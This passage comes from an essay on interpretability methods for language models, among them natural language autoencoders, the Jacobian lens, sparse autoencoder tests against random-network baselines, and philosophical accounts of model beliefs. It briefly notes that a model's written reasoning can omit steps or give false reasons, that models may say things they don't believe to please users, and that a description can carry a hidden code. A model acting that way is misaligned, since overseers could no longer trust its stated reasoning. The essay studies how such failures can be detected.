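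They add that explanations are for people, so the best explanation depends partly on what the interpreter already understands and what she wants to do. Someone who has to guarantee that a model is safe needs a more precise explanation than someone who wants to make a rough change to its behaviour.

This is a good answer to anyone who demands a method without assumptions, but a weaker one to Pierucci and colleagues, who could accept all of it and still ask for methods with different assumptions. Davidson's interpreter has to assume at first that a speaker is mostly right, but she can attribute mistakes later. Researchers can likewise start with a theory of features and revise it when it fails. A pattern that appears under several different theories is also less likely to be a product of any one of them.

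Research on animal communication can begin without human meanings. Pierucci and colleagues describe TweetyBERT, a network that learned to pick out notes, syllables and phrases in recordings of canary song. Its design involves assumptions about sound, but it doesn't require the songs to express anything people could say.

### Natural language autoencoders

A newer kind of autoencoder puts activations directly into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes two networks that Anthropic trains together. The first, the verbaliser, is a copy of the model under study. It receives an activation in place of one word in its prompt and describes it in a few short paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor, is a copy of the model's earlier layers. It tries to recover the activation from the description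 alone.

If V(h) is the verbaliser's description of activation h, and R is the reconstructor, training minimises

loss = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The researchers report the share of variance explained:

share = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. The share is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing h̄, and 1 if it is always exactly right. For example, if guessing h̄ gives an average error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's average error is 0.15, the share is 0.7. The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, so training makes it more likely to write descriptions that lead to good reconstructions.

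The loss doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable. The verbaliser writes nonsense at first because it has never encountered a middle-layer activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read the beginnings of many texts and summarise what a language model might be thinking about at that point. They trained both networks on these summaries before the main training. This first step typically brought the share of variance explained to 0.3–0.4, and the main training raised it to 0.6–0.8. In some early runs without the summaries, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving.

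The familiar language in the descriptions comes largely from Claude's summaries and a penalty that discourages the verbaliser's writing from drifting too far. The method would produce English even if English were a poor way to express what the activations contain.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found evidence that the descriptions are informative. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their points or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so the reconstructor doesn't seem to rely on a code hidden in the exact wording. The descriptions also became more useful for answering questions about the model that the researchers knew the answers to, although some gains were small, such as a rise in accuracy from 83% to 86% on one test.

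An intervention provided more direct evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of the line, the verbaliser's description mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description and changed related words to match, such as "carrots" to "cheese". They gave the original and edited descriptions to the reconstructor, took the difference between the two resulting activations, and steered the model in the direction of that difference.

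When the intervention was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended the next line with "mouse" or "house". The intervention worked only about half the time and sometimes produced odd endings such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Since the edited description contained the word "mouse", the push might just have made that word more likely. A second experiment addressed this possibility. A user asked the model for an odd number, but the prompt also contained a rule that rewarded even numbers, and the model almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and pushed the model accordingly, which made it much more likely to give an odd number. But this behaviour was sensitive to small details of the prompt, and the experiment did not seem to work on the public version of the model.

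The descriptions also contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, one description named a particular record that the text didn't mention. Claims about a text's general theme were more reliable. Removing true claims from a description usually harmed the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show which individual claims were false.

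### Good reconstructions from false descriptions

In August 2026, other researchers tested how much the descriptions depend on Claude's summaries. They used Anthropic's published code to train natural language autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and changed only the summaries.

The researchers first added the same sentence to every summary, saying that Carthage must be destroyed. After training on these summaries, the verbaliser reliably repeated the sentence, but it stopped doing so within the first 100 of the main training's roughly 780 steps. The researchers then had Claude work a love of Carthage into the summaries themselves. Mentions of Carthage fell to 9% of descriptions within 100 steps and to 0.6% within 200. The verbaliser probably dropped the remarks because they took up limited space without helping the reconstructor.

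For the most revealing test, Claude wrote false statements loosely related to each text. The table compares the resulting autoencoder with an ordinary one. "Before" and "after" refer to the main training, and a claim is plausible if it is true of the text. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the claims and could give partial credit.

| Starting summaries | Variance explained, before | Variance explained, after | Plausible claims, before | Plausible claims, after |
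|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The version that started with false summaries eventually reconstructed almost as well as the ordinary version, even though 99.3% of its claims were still implausible. The ordinary version's claims became less plausible as its reconstructions improved.

A few true statements may explain most of this result. Claude usually quoted the end of the text correctly even when it was supposed to write only falsehoods. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraphs of ordinary summaries, which describe the end of the text, still reached 0.67.

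Another possibility is that the false statements contain clues about the texts. For example, Claude wrote that a Latin American textile craft came from fishing villages in fourteenth-century Portugal. A reconstructor that had learned how Claude's false statements relate to the texts might still infer that this text was about a craft.

There is a more general reason why reconstruction can't establish that a description is true. Let π be a rule that replaces every description with a different one, so that "textiles" might become "fishing", without ever turning two descriptions into the same one. A new reconstructor R′ can undo the replacement before reading the description:

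R′(π(d)) = R(d)

Both reconstructors produce the same activation, so they have the same loss. This resembles Putnam's permutation, which changes what every word refers to but keeps the same sentences true. A paraphrase test wouldn't detect such a code, because a French translation of a false statement is still false.

The reconstructor starts as part of a language model that already associates the word "textiles" with textiles, so true descriptions should have an advantage. The test on Qwen suggests that this advantage can be very small. A description that leads to a good reconstruction carries information about the activation, but it may still be wrong about what the activation represents.

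The rhyming experiment is better evidence because it tests the effect of particular words. If "rabbit" in the description had been a code for something unrelated, changing it to "mouse" would probably not have made the model write about a mouse. But the result supports only the part of the description that the researchers edited.

The researchers caution that they tested one small, fairly old model and used a fifth as many documents as Anthropic had used to train an autoencoder for it. Larger models may give better results. In Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28% about named people or things and 24% about other details. Yet that autoencoder explained only 0.61 of the variance, less than either version in the table, so here too, explaining more variance didn't go with more truthful descriptions.

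### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens links activations to words without training a network to describe them. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues use it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) to find a direction for each word or word fragment in a model's vocabulary. Moving an activation along that direction tends to make the model more likely to produce the word, immediately or later in the text.

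To find these directions, the researchers calculate how a tiny change to an activation h in one layer would alter the activations near the model's output, at the same point in the text and at later points. For tiny changes, a table of numbers called a Jacobian describes this effect. They average the Jacobians over many positions in a thousand texts, then apply the model's own matrix U for turning final activations into scores for words:

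J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h

word scores = U · J · h

This leaves out a rescaling step before U. Each row of U·J is the direction for one word. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the row for "spider" is (3, −1). The activation (2, 1) then gets a score of 3·2 − 1·1 = 5 for "spider". The researchers average because they want effects that hold across many texts, and a change might promote "spider" in one text for reasons specific to it.

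In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the activation's strength along the "spider" direction with its strength along the "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps on 50 questions changed the answer as expected 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

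The lens is built to return words, so the fact that it does is weak evidence of how familiar a model's concepts are. The interventions are more informative because they show that the model uses these directions to work out answers, which the design of the lens didn't guarantee.

### What lies outside the word directions

Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of an activation a small number of word directions could describe. In the layers where the lens worked well, about 25 directions were typically active at a time. Together they explained at most 10 percentage points more of the variance in the activations than the same number of random directions could. This figure depends on the limit of about 25, because there are more word directions than there are numbers in an activation, so a large enough combination of them might describe any activation completely.

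A part of a concept's direction that accounts for little of the variance can still have a large effect on the model's answers. The researchers split the direction for each whole concept, such as a particular sport, into a part made of word directions and a remainder. The word-direction part accounted for a median of only 6% to 7% of the variance. They then asked the model to think of something in a category and name it, and tried to replace its choice by swapping one part or the other. Swapping the word-direction part put the new choice among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for the remainder.

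Some of the other 90% or so carries information that people can easily describe, so it doesn't all consist of alien concepts. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish and the researchers replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so it must also have kept track of the language in some other way.

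The model also used the length of a line without putting it into words. When it continued a text with fixed-width lines, it broke them in about the right place, although no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and changing them changed the answer. The model therefore used an unfamiliar code for a familiar idea when it broke lines.

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the word directions with the features of a sparse autoencoder. Even in the layers with the most overlap, only about 15% of the features pointed mainly along a few word directions, not counting those that simply trigger the next word. Most of the others seemed to track grammar or formatting. One fired on the first digit of a page range in an academic citation, and another on section headings in academic papers. People can describe these patterns, even though the word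 directions don't express them.

Some of the rest may be less familiar. The lens has directions only for single words and word fragments, so it may not clearly show a concept that takes a phrase to express. For example, "blackmail" appeared only as "black". The researchers also tried a version that describes activations in short phrases. Its reconstructor first learns what the phrases stand for and then stays fixed, which leaves less room for a private code than in a natural language autoencoder. This version explained 31% of the variance in Haiku 4.5, on a rescaled measure that isn't directly comparable with the 10% figure.

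The researchers could not make sense of some of the original lens's results. They don't know whether these were noise, concepts without a one-word name, or meaningful content they failed to recognise, and they haven't measured how common such cases are. Their description of the rest as mostly grammar and formatting is also uncertain, because it relies on a sparse autoencoder and automatic labels for its features. If an explainer model gave an unfamiliar feature a familiar label, this comparison would not reveal the mistake.

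## What counts as evidence that nothing coherent is there

Any feature that interpreters can't label raises the same doubt as the results Gurnee and colleagues couldn't make sense of. The interpreters may lack the concept, their method may be wrong, or there may be no pattern to find.

Suppose a researcher reads 100 texts that activate a feature and can't say what they have in common. The texts might share a property she has no concept for, the autoencoder might have merged pieces of two ordinary concepts into one feature, or nothing might connect the texts. How much she learns from her failure depends on how often her method succeeds when there is something to find.

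Korznikov and colleagues measured this on artificial data. They built activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others, and trained four designs of sparse autoencoder to recover them. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth 43%. The autoencoders recovered the most common features and missed nearly all the rare ones.

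Suppose the researcher starts out thinking that a model is as likely to have a certain feature as to lack it. If her method finds 8% of real features, a failed search should barely change her mind:

P(absent | not found) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.92) ≈ 0.52

If a search uses the design that finds 43% of features, failing to find a feature raises the probability that it is absent to 0.64. When Korznikov and colleagues made every feature equally common, the same design recovered 99.9% of them, so a failed search would have been strong evidence of absence. Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so we don't know which of these recovery rates is closest to the rate in a real model.

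### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the analysis tested many spots without correcting for chance matches. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research needs similar checks. If a method finds structure in a network that can't contain it, the same finding in a trained network is weak evidence that the structure is there.

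Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this check on sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared each trained model with three null models:

- the model before any training
- the model with random numbers in place of all its learned weights
- the same, but with the learned embeddings kept (the lists of numbers that stand for word fragments at the input)

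In a control condition, each word got new random numbers every time it occurred, so the network could not recognise it.

The researchers trained autoencoders on the trained networks, the random networks and a control, then sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model labelled each feature, then used the label to judge which highlighted words in other examples had activated it. In many settings, especially with larger models, labels for the random networks scored about as well as labels for the trained ones. Labels for the control scored near chance.

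Most of the features in the random networks seem to have been simple, such as one that fired on "tasks" and another that fired on "small". Random layers scramble the numbers that represent a word, but they do so consistently, so an autoencoder can still pick the word out. The pattern is real, but it comes from the text rather than from training.

Some of the labels made the features sound much more sophisticated than they were. In a network with entirely random weights, one feature fired on "Stark" in "Starkville" and "Tony Stark". Its label began "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". A researcher who saw only this label might have thought the network had a concept of authority.

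Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks when they measured how many different words activated each feature. In trained networks, but not random ones, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words. Only the trained networks had features that responded to many different words and still fitted their labels well. The label scores did not reflect this difference. They were high for both kinds of network, so they can't show whether there is anything coherent in the trained ones.

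Researchers can turn the comparison into a statistical test. They apply the same method to many random networks and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

With 100 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to probes on BERT, an older language model. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat random guessing in every layer, but the test could not distinguish them in any layer from probes on 100 random versions of BERT.

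The probe's accuracy is poor evidence of what BERT learned to compute. A review that contains the word "awful" is probably negative, and random layers pass on enough information about the word for a probe to use. The result leaves open whether BERT ignores sentiment.

A second experiment had a more positive result, using probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. In the null model, which passed the same learned embeddings through random layers, this fell to about 38%. The trained layers preserved the information better, and the difference was clear by the last layers. Because both models used the learned embeddings, the test could show what the later layers contributed.

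### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues also tested real language models, but put the randomness in the autoencoder instead of the model. One version had random feature directions that never changed. Another had directions that could move only a limited distance from their random starting points. A third fixed at random what each feature responded to, and learned only its firing threshold and direction. If the usual tests detect whether an autoencoder has found a model's own features, these versions should do badly.

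| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Labels predict when features fire | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Single features pick out concepts such as sentiment | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Edits change one fact and leave related facts alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The fact-editing test might, for example, change the model's answer about which country Paris is in to Japan, while the model still says that Parisians speak French. Some of the small gaps in these tests were consistent. Across models, layers and versions, the fully trained autoencoders did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on picking out concepts and in 20 of 30 on editing facts.

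The most successful random version is also less random than it sounds. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random start is almost perpendicular to any given feature f of the model. The autoencoder could therefore learn the direction

0.8 × start + 0.6 × f

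This vector has length one, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, and it stays within the limit while pointing substantially towards f. Training the autoencoder could also change when each feature fired, which is what the labels describe. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the firing patterns at random, only about 30% of the features had labels that scored above 0.7.

So the high scores don't show that an autoencoder's directions are the ones the model uses. They also give no reason to think the model lacks features, because all the activations came from trained models. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not a verdict on autoencoders themselves.

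### Different features from repeated runs

If a model has a definite set of features, two autoencoders trained on it should find roughly the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting values. They then matched the features to maximize total similarity, and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the directions that detect the feature and those that reconstruct it.

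The two runs shared only 30% of their features on Llama 3 8B, with lists of about 131,000 features, and 42% on the much smaller Pythia 160M, with lists of about 33,000. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the others.

Many of the features that didn't reappear in the second run still had good labels. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. Its closest match in the second run was almost unrelated. Both runs used text containing these citations, so the second autoencoder must have divided up the activations differently. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a set of features is a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

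Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked more closely at the features that fail to reappear across training runs. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. The unstable features fired less often, and their labels tended to describe fragments of words. Removing them did little harm to the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to make up for their firing less often.

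But together, the unstable features occupied much the same region of the activations in every run. Suppose a model stores something in a plane, as it does with the days of the week. One autoencoder might describe the plane with a horizontal and a vertical direction, and another with two diagonals. Both would have found the same plane, even though they had no direction in common. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data. Autoencoders reliably recovered features that had their own directions, but recovered features crowded into a plane only about a quarter of the time. The researchers caution that this may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

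*PhysSAE* (2026) found a similar split in networks that solve equations from physics. Matched features from different autoencoder runs had an average similarity of only about 0.35. Yet causal effects stayed about as concentrated in a few features when the researchers retrained the networks themselves.

Feature stability also distinguishes trained networks from random ones better than label scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, but many labels still scored well.

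How stable the features are depends partly on choices unrelated to the model. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reached an average similarity of 0.80 between runs on a language model by choosing the autoencoder's design carefully. Gerasimov and colleagues found that an older design had almost no unstable features but reconstructed the activations less accurately. A stable result can still be wrong, because a method can make the same mistake in every run. For example, an autoencoder might combine "red" and "car" every time because doing so reduces its penalty.

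### Counting the bits a label saves

Dennett's idea that a real pattern allows a shorter description suggests a way to test labels without asking whether they sound plausible. Suppose a feature fires on 100 of 10,000 texts. A researcher wants to tell a colleague who has the same texts which ones they are. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, she needs

log₂ C(10,000, 100) ≈ 803 bits

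where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. (This leaves out the few bits needed to state how many texts there are in each group, here and below.)

Now suppose she has a label, such as "asks for a refund", that is true of 150 texts, including 90 of the 100. Her colleague can find the 150 texts himself. She only has to tell him which 90 of them activate the feature, and which 10 of the other 9,850 do:

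log₂ C(150, 90) + log₂ C(9,850, 10) ≈ 142 + 111 = 253 bits

She must also send the label. Choosing a word from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 15.6 bits, so a ten-word label takes 156. The total is about 409 bits, which saves 394. A label that just lists the 100 texts saves nothing, because it takes as many bits as the list it replaces.

The same arithmetic explains what is wrong with contrived labels. If "bok" means "cat", each small dog called "bok" at dusk is an exception, and identifying one exception among 10,000 occasions takes about 13 bits. Adding "or small dog at dusk" to the label takes five words, or 78 bits, so the longer label shortens the total description only if it covers about seven such dogs.

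The researcher should also find out how many bits she could have saved by luck. Suppose she picks 100 texts at random and tries a million unrelated labels, each true of 150 texts. A typical label would cover one or two of her 100, but the best of the million would probably cover about ten. That label would shorten the list from 803 bits to about 784, but she would need 20 bits to tell her colleague which label she chose, so she would save nothing overall. The label for the real feature, which also takes 20 bits to identify, would save about 530 bits.

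A random set of texts is an easy standard to beat. Even the feature that fired on "tasks" in a random network would beat it, since "contains the word 'tasks'" is a short and accurate label. Beating this standard by a wide margin therefore shows that a feature follows a pattern. To find out whether the pattern comes from training, the researcher has to compare the feature with the best-labelled features from a network with random weights.

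Every direction in a network also has a short description if the collection of texts is large enough. An activation in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers. At 7 bits each, a researcher can send a direction in about 16,000 bits, and a colleague with a copy of the model can work out which texts activate it. If a feature fires on 10,000 of a million texts, listing them takes about 80,800 bits. Sending the direction therefore takes far fewer bits, even if the researcher picked it at random. So she needs to find a larger saving than she would get for a random direction with the same kind of description.

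Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied the principle to whole autoencoders. A typical autoencoder for GPT-2 has 25,000 features, with about 65 active at a time. Saying which feature is active takes about 14.6 bits and giving its strength takes 7, so the cost per word fragment is

65 × (7 + 14.6) ≈ 1,405 bits

Sending the activation itself would take 5,376 bits but would avoid the autoencoder's reconstruction errors. An autoencoder could instead memorise the data by giving each possible text its own feature. Only one feature would be active at a time, but the list of features would be impossibly long, and identifying the active one would take about 2,000 bits by the same formula. (The paper gives 13,993, apparently from multiplying two terms that the formula adds.)

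In a test on handwritten digits, the autoencoder with the shortest description had features that looked like pen strokes. Autoencoders with fewer active features learned whole digits, and those with more learned small fragments. The method has no built-in information about how people write, so it could in principle also favour features that no one has a name for.

Description length can help distinguish a missing concept from a missing pattern. Suppose no label saves any bits in describing when a feature fires, but a small classifier trained on examples predicts when it will, and sending the classifier takes fewer bits than sending a list of when the feature fires. Then there is a pattern that people haven't put into words. If neither labels nor classifiers save more bits than they do for a random feature, it is more likely that there is no pattern.

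### Criteria for absence

Researchers can reasonably argue that a feature is empty if it saves no bits over a null model, doesn't reappear across runs and contexts, has no specific effect when they intervene on it, and doesn't respond predictably to new inputs. The table lists the results to expect under each explanation for a failed interpretation.

| Test | The interpreter lacks the concept | The method is wrong | There is no pattern |
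|---|---|---|---|
| Description length | A classifier saves bits, though labels don't | Another method's features save bits | Nothing beats the null model |
| Repeated runs | The feature comes back | The feature may vary, but its region comes back | Neither comes back |
| Interventions | Specific effects | Specific effects from some other feature or group | The same effects as random directions |
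| New inputs | A classifier predicts the firing | Predictions improve with another method | Predictions stay at chance |

No single row is decisive. For instance, the description-length test can't detect patterns in features that fire too rarely. If a feature fires on 5 texts out of 10,000, listing those texts takes only 60 bits, so even a perfect ten-word label would use more bits than it saved. If the feature fired at the same rate across a million texts, the list would take about 6,200 bits, and the label would save far more bits than it used. Before a researcher treats a lack of savings as evidence that there is no pattern, she should check that she had enough examples for a good label to save bits.

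A feature that shows no effect under intervention isn't necessarily empty either. A network may have several routes to the same answer, and when researchers remove one, another can take over. Removing the feature may therefore have a clear effect once they remove its backups as well. The puzzling pair in Gemma does have specific effects, which is evidence that it isn't empty.

New inputs can show that a label fits only the examples it came from. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested features without using labels. They showed a language model 15 texts that activated a feature, asked it to write ten similar ones, and checked how many of these activated the feature. Most features did well. But of 1,347 features that had scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 activated on half of the new texts or fewer, including 23 that activated on a fifth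 or fewer.

The new texts could have been poor imitations, so people compared some of them with the originals without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its examples, and gave 83% of genuine examples the same rating.

This result also fits all three explanations. The feature might respond to a difference that neither people nor the language model detected. The autoencoder might have learned a more specific feature that activates in its place on some texts, so that a feature for mathematics doesn't activate when one for algebra does. Or the feature might respond to an arbitrary subset of the texts. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could train a classifier on the texts that activated the feature and those that didn't. If the classifier predicted the feature's response to new texts, the subset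 would not be arbitrary. Researchers could also check whether other features activated whenever this one unexpectedly didn't.

When researchers find nothing coherent, their result applies only to the feature, layer and kinds of input they tested. A feature that seems to follow no pattern in English prose may still follow a clear one in computer code.

### Why nobody can prove that there is no pattern

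One short description shows that a pattern exists, but showing that there is none requires ruling out every short description, including those nobody has thought of. Mathematicians make this precise with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string of digits. A very short program can print a million alternating zeros and ones. A string has no pattern, in this sense, if no program much shorter than the string can print it.

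Patternless strings are extremely common. There are so few short programs that fewer than one string in a thousand can be produced by a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. Yet it is very hard to prove that a particular string is patternless. Chaitin (1974) studied such limits on proof in *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems*. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof, and a string's complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Chaitin's theorem states that for each consistent, sufficiently strong formal system, there is a number L such that the system can't prove that any particular string has complexity greater than L.

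The proof uses a hypothetical program that searches every possible proof in the system until it finds one showing that some string has complexity greater than a million, then prints that string. Suppose the program's instructions, including the axioms, take 10,000 bits, and writing down the number one million takes another 20. If the program ever stopped, a 10,020-bit program would have printed a string that the system had proved to need more than a million bits. So a system that proves only true statements about complexity can't contain such a proof. Chaitin compares the argument to Berry's paradox, in which a phrase like "the smallest number that nobody can name in under twelve words" names that number in eleven.

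The theorem limits only what the system can prove about complexity. As the online mathematics reference nLab explains, only finitely many strings have a complexity of L or less, so all the others exceed it. The system may be able to prove this general fact, but it can't prove that any particular string has a complexity above L.

The theorem may not rule out a proof for a list as short as the 803 bits in the example. Running every shorter program to check would still be infeasible, because there are about 2⁸⁰³ of them, and some run forever without showing any sign that they will.

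Researchers can prove narrower claims. They can test every label on a list of a million and show that none saves more than 20 bits, or show that no weighted sum of the activations separates two sets of texts. But someone could still find a label that wasn't on the list, as researchers eventually did for the discs in Othello-GPT.

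## Whether a model's beliefs and goals are coherent enough to interpret

A researcher might work out what a model as a whole believes and wants without being able to label many of its features, just as people understand a speaker without labelling anything inside his head. The model's answers might also contradict one another too often for any set of beliefs to fit them, even if every feature had a clear label.

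### How much incoherence an interpreter can allow

Davidson held that having one belief requires having many related ones. In "Mental Events" (1970), he included preferences and intentions in this requirement. If a man says "It's raining" but hangs out his laundry to dry, an interpreter has some reason to doubt that he believes it.

Davidson still had to account for irrational people. In "Paradoxes of Irrationality" (1982), he describes a man who throws a fallen branch into a hedge so nobody will trip over it. On the way home, the man worries that the branch is sticking out of the hedge and, against his own better judgment, goes back to put it where he found it. Davidson explained such behaviour by dividing the mind into parts. Each part is mostly rational, but a desire in one part can cause something in another without being a good reason for it. He could therefore accept quite serious incoherence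 between parts, as long as each part was coherent enough to interpret.

Dennett's test is weaker. It uses what he called the intentional stance, which means treating a system as rational, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. If this works reliably across many situations, the system has beliefs, whatever is going on inside it. But attributing beliefs and desires must help us predict what the system will do. Dennett gave the example of a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. We can predict that it will stay put without attributing those attitudes to it.

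The intentional stance assumes that a system is rational, so it fails where the system is incoherent, but it can still work for other parts of the system's behavior. Dennett discussed a boy who sells lemonade for 12 cents a glass and gives 11 cents change for a quarter. The boy might be wrong about the price, the coins or the subtraction, and Dennett thought there might be no fact about which mistaken belief to attribute to him. A customer can still predict that he will take the money and hand over a glass.

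### Whether models act on what they represent

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein examine whether language models have internal states that represent the world and stable dispositions to act. Most theories of belief require both. Goldstein and Levinstein think language models have the internal states, but stable dispositions are harder to establish. These dispositions matter most to followers of Davidson and Dennett, who identify beliefs and desires by the behaviour they explain.

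A chatbot can do little except write, but people also do many things by writing. Goldstein and Levinstein cite experiments in which models played the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. An older ChatGPT model that had already played the responder tended to make more generous offers when it became the proposer. The model may have been planning, or the earlier text may have swayed it. Coding agents are better evidence because they break a task into steps, run tests and change the plan when a test fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believes the test failed and wants to fix the code.

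Goldstein and Levinstein list three complications. Agents get their goals from users, they often start each session with no memory of the last, and their behaviour comes from a mixture of training and instructions that may not add up to one set of goals. The first two seem minor, since employees also get goals from other people and a person with amnesia still has beliefs, but the third threatens coherence.

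They consider instability the most serious problem. A small change in wording can change a model's behaviour a lot, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing any one goal. They suggest two replies. Each conversation may produce a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a good poem. Alternatively, one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain all the different answers, and the model may sometimes say things it doesn't believe.

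The second reply is too easy if an interpreter decides what would please the user only after reading the answer, because she could then explain any answer that way. To test the reply, she would have to say in advance which answer each user would prefer, then check whether the model's answers changed to match.

### Keeping a log of beliefs and goals

Chalmers wants researchers to find attitudes such as beliefs and goals by examining a model's internals. The thought log he proposes for a chess program might record the goal of winning, then an 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move. A complete log is probably impossible, because anyone who believes that it is hot arguably also believes that it is hot or Tuesday, and so on without end. He therefore suggests logging only the currently active attitudes, or the most important ones.

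A list of active concepts isn't enough to show what a model believes or wants. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a whole sentence doesn't show whether the model believes it, wants it to be true or is only supposing it for the sake of argument. Chalmers uses a broad notion of these attitudes that doesn't require a mind, so a thermostat can represent that a room is at 60 degrees and have the goal of bringing it to 70.

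None of the current methods produces such a log. Sparse autoencoders mostly find concepts. Jiahai Feng and colleagues got closer to whole sentences by using one probe for names, another for countries and a third for which name goes with which country. Together, the probes let them read off that Greg lives in Italy. But to train a probe for goals, researchers would already need to know some of the model's goals. A model's written reasoning contains whole sentences, including statements of goals, but it can leave out important steps or give false reasons for an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoders also produce sentences, but with too many false details to be a reliable log.

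In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that internal findings are too fragile to establish beliefs by themselves. They discuss classifiers that learned to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations, but failed on statements containing "not". Later researchers found two directions related to truth, one of which reverses for negated statements. In a simplified version, with t = 1 for a true statement and t = −1 for a false one, the relevant part of the activation is

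"Paris is in France": t(g + p)

"Paris is not in France": t(g − p)

A classifier trained only on statements without "not" could learn the direction g + p. If g and p are perpendicular and equally long, its score for a negated statement is

t(g + p)·(g − p) = t(‖g‖² − ‖p‖²) = 0

so it can only guess. A classifier that used g alone would work for both kinds of statement. The failure would look like incoherence in the model, as if it had no settled view about negated statements, when the fault was in the classifier.

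Friedman and Duede are more worried about distinguishing belief from acceptance, which means treating something as true for practical purposes. A builder planning her budget might accept that a job will cost the maximum estimate without believing it will. A probe for truth could respond the same way to both states. Philosophers tell them apart by changing the circumstances. New evidence about costs should change the builder's belief, while a change in how much she stands to lose should change only what she accepts. Friedman and Duede add that a model might have different beliefs in different contexts, which a probe trained in one context would miss.

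They conclude that researchers should study behaviour across many realistic settings and also use internal methods. That is good advice, but the belief-or-acceptance problem doesn't count against internal evidence as such. Researchers could raise the stakes in a prompt without changing the evidence, then check both the model's answer and the probe. If the answer became more cautious while the probe's reading stayed the same, that would be some evidence that the model has a belief separate from what it accepts in practice.

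### Several processes behind one answer

Good behaviour can also mislead an interpreter. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that broad success doesn't show whether a model understands a principle or relies on many shortcuts. Models often use several processes at once. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one process estimates that the answer is near 92, another finds the last two digits, 95, and a third finds the last digit, 5. Together, they give 95.

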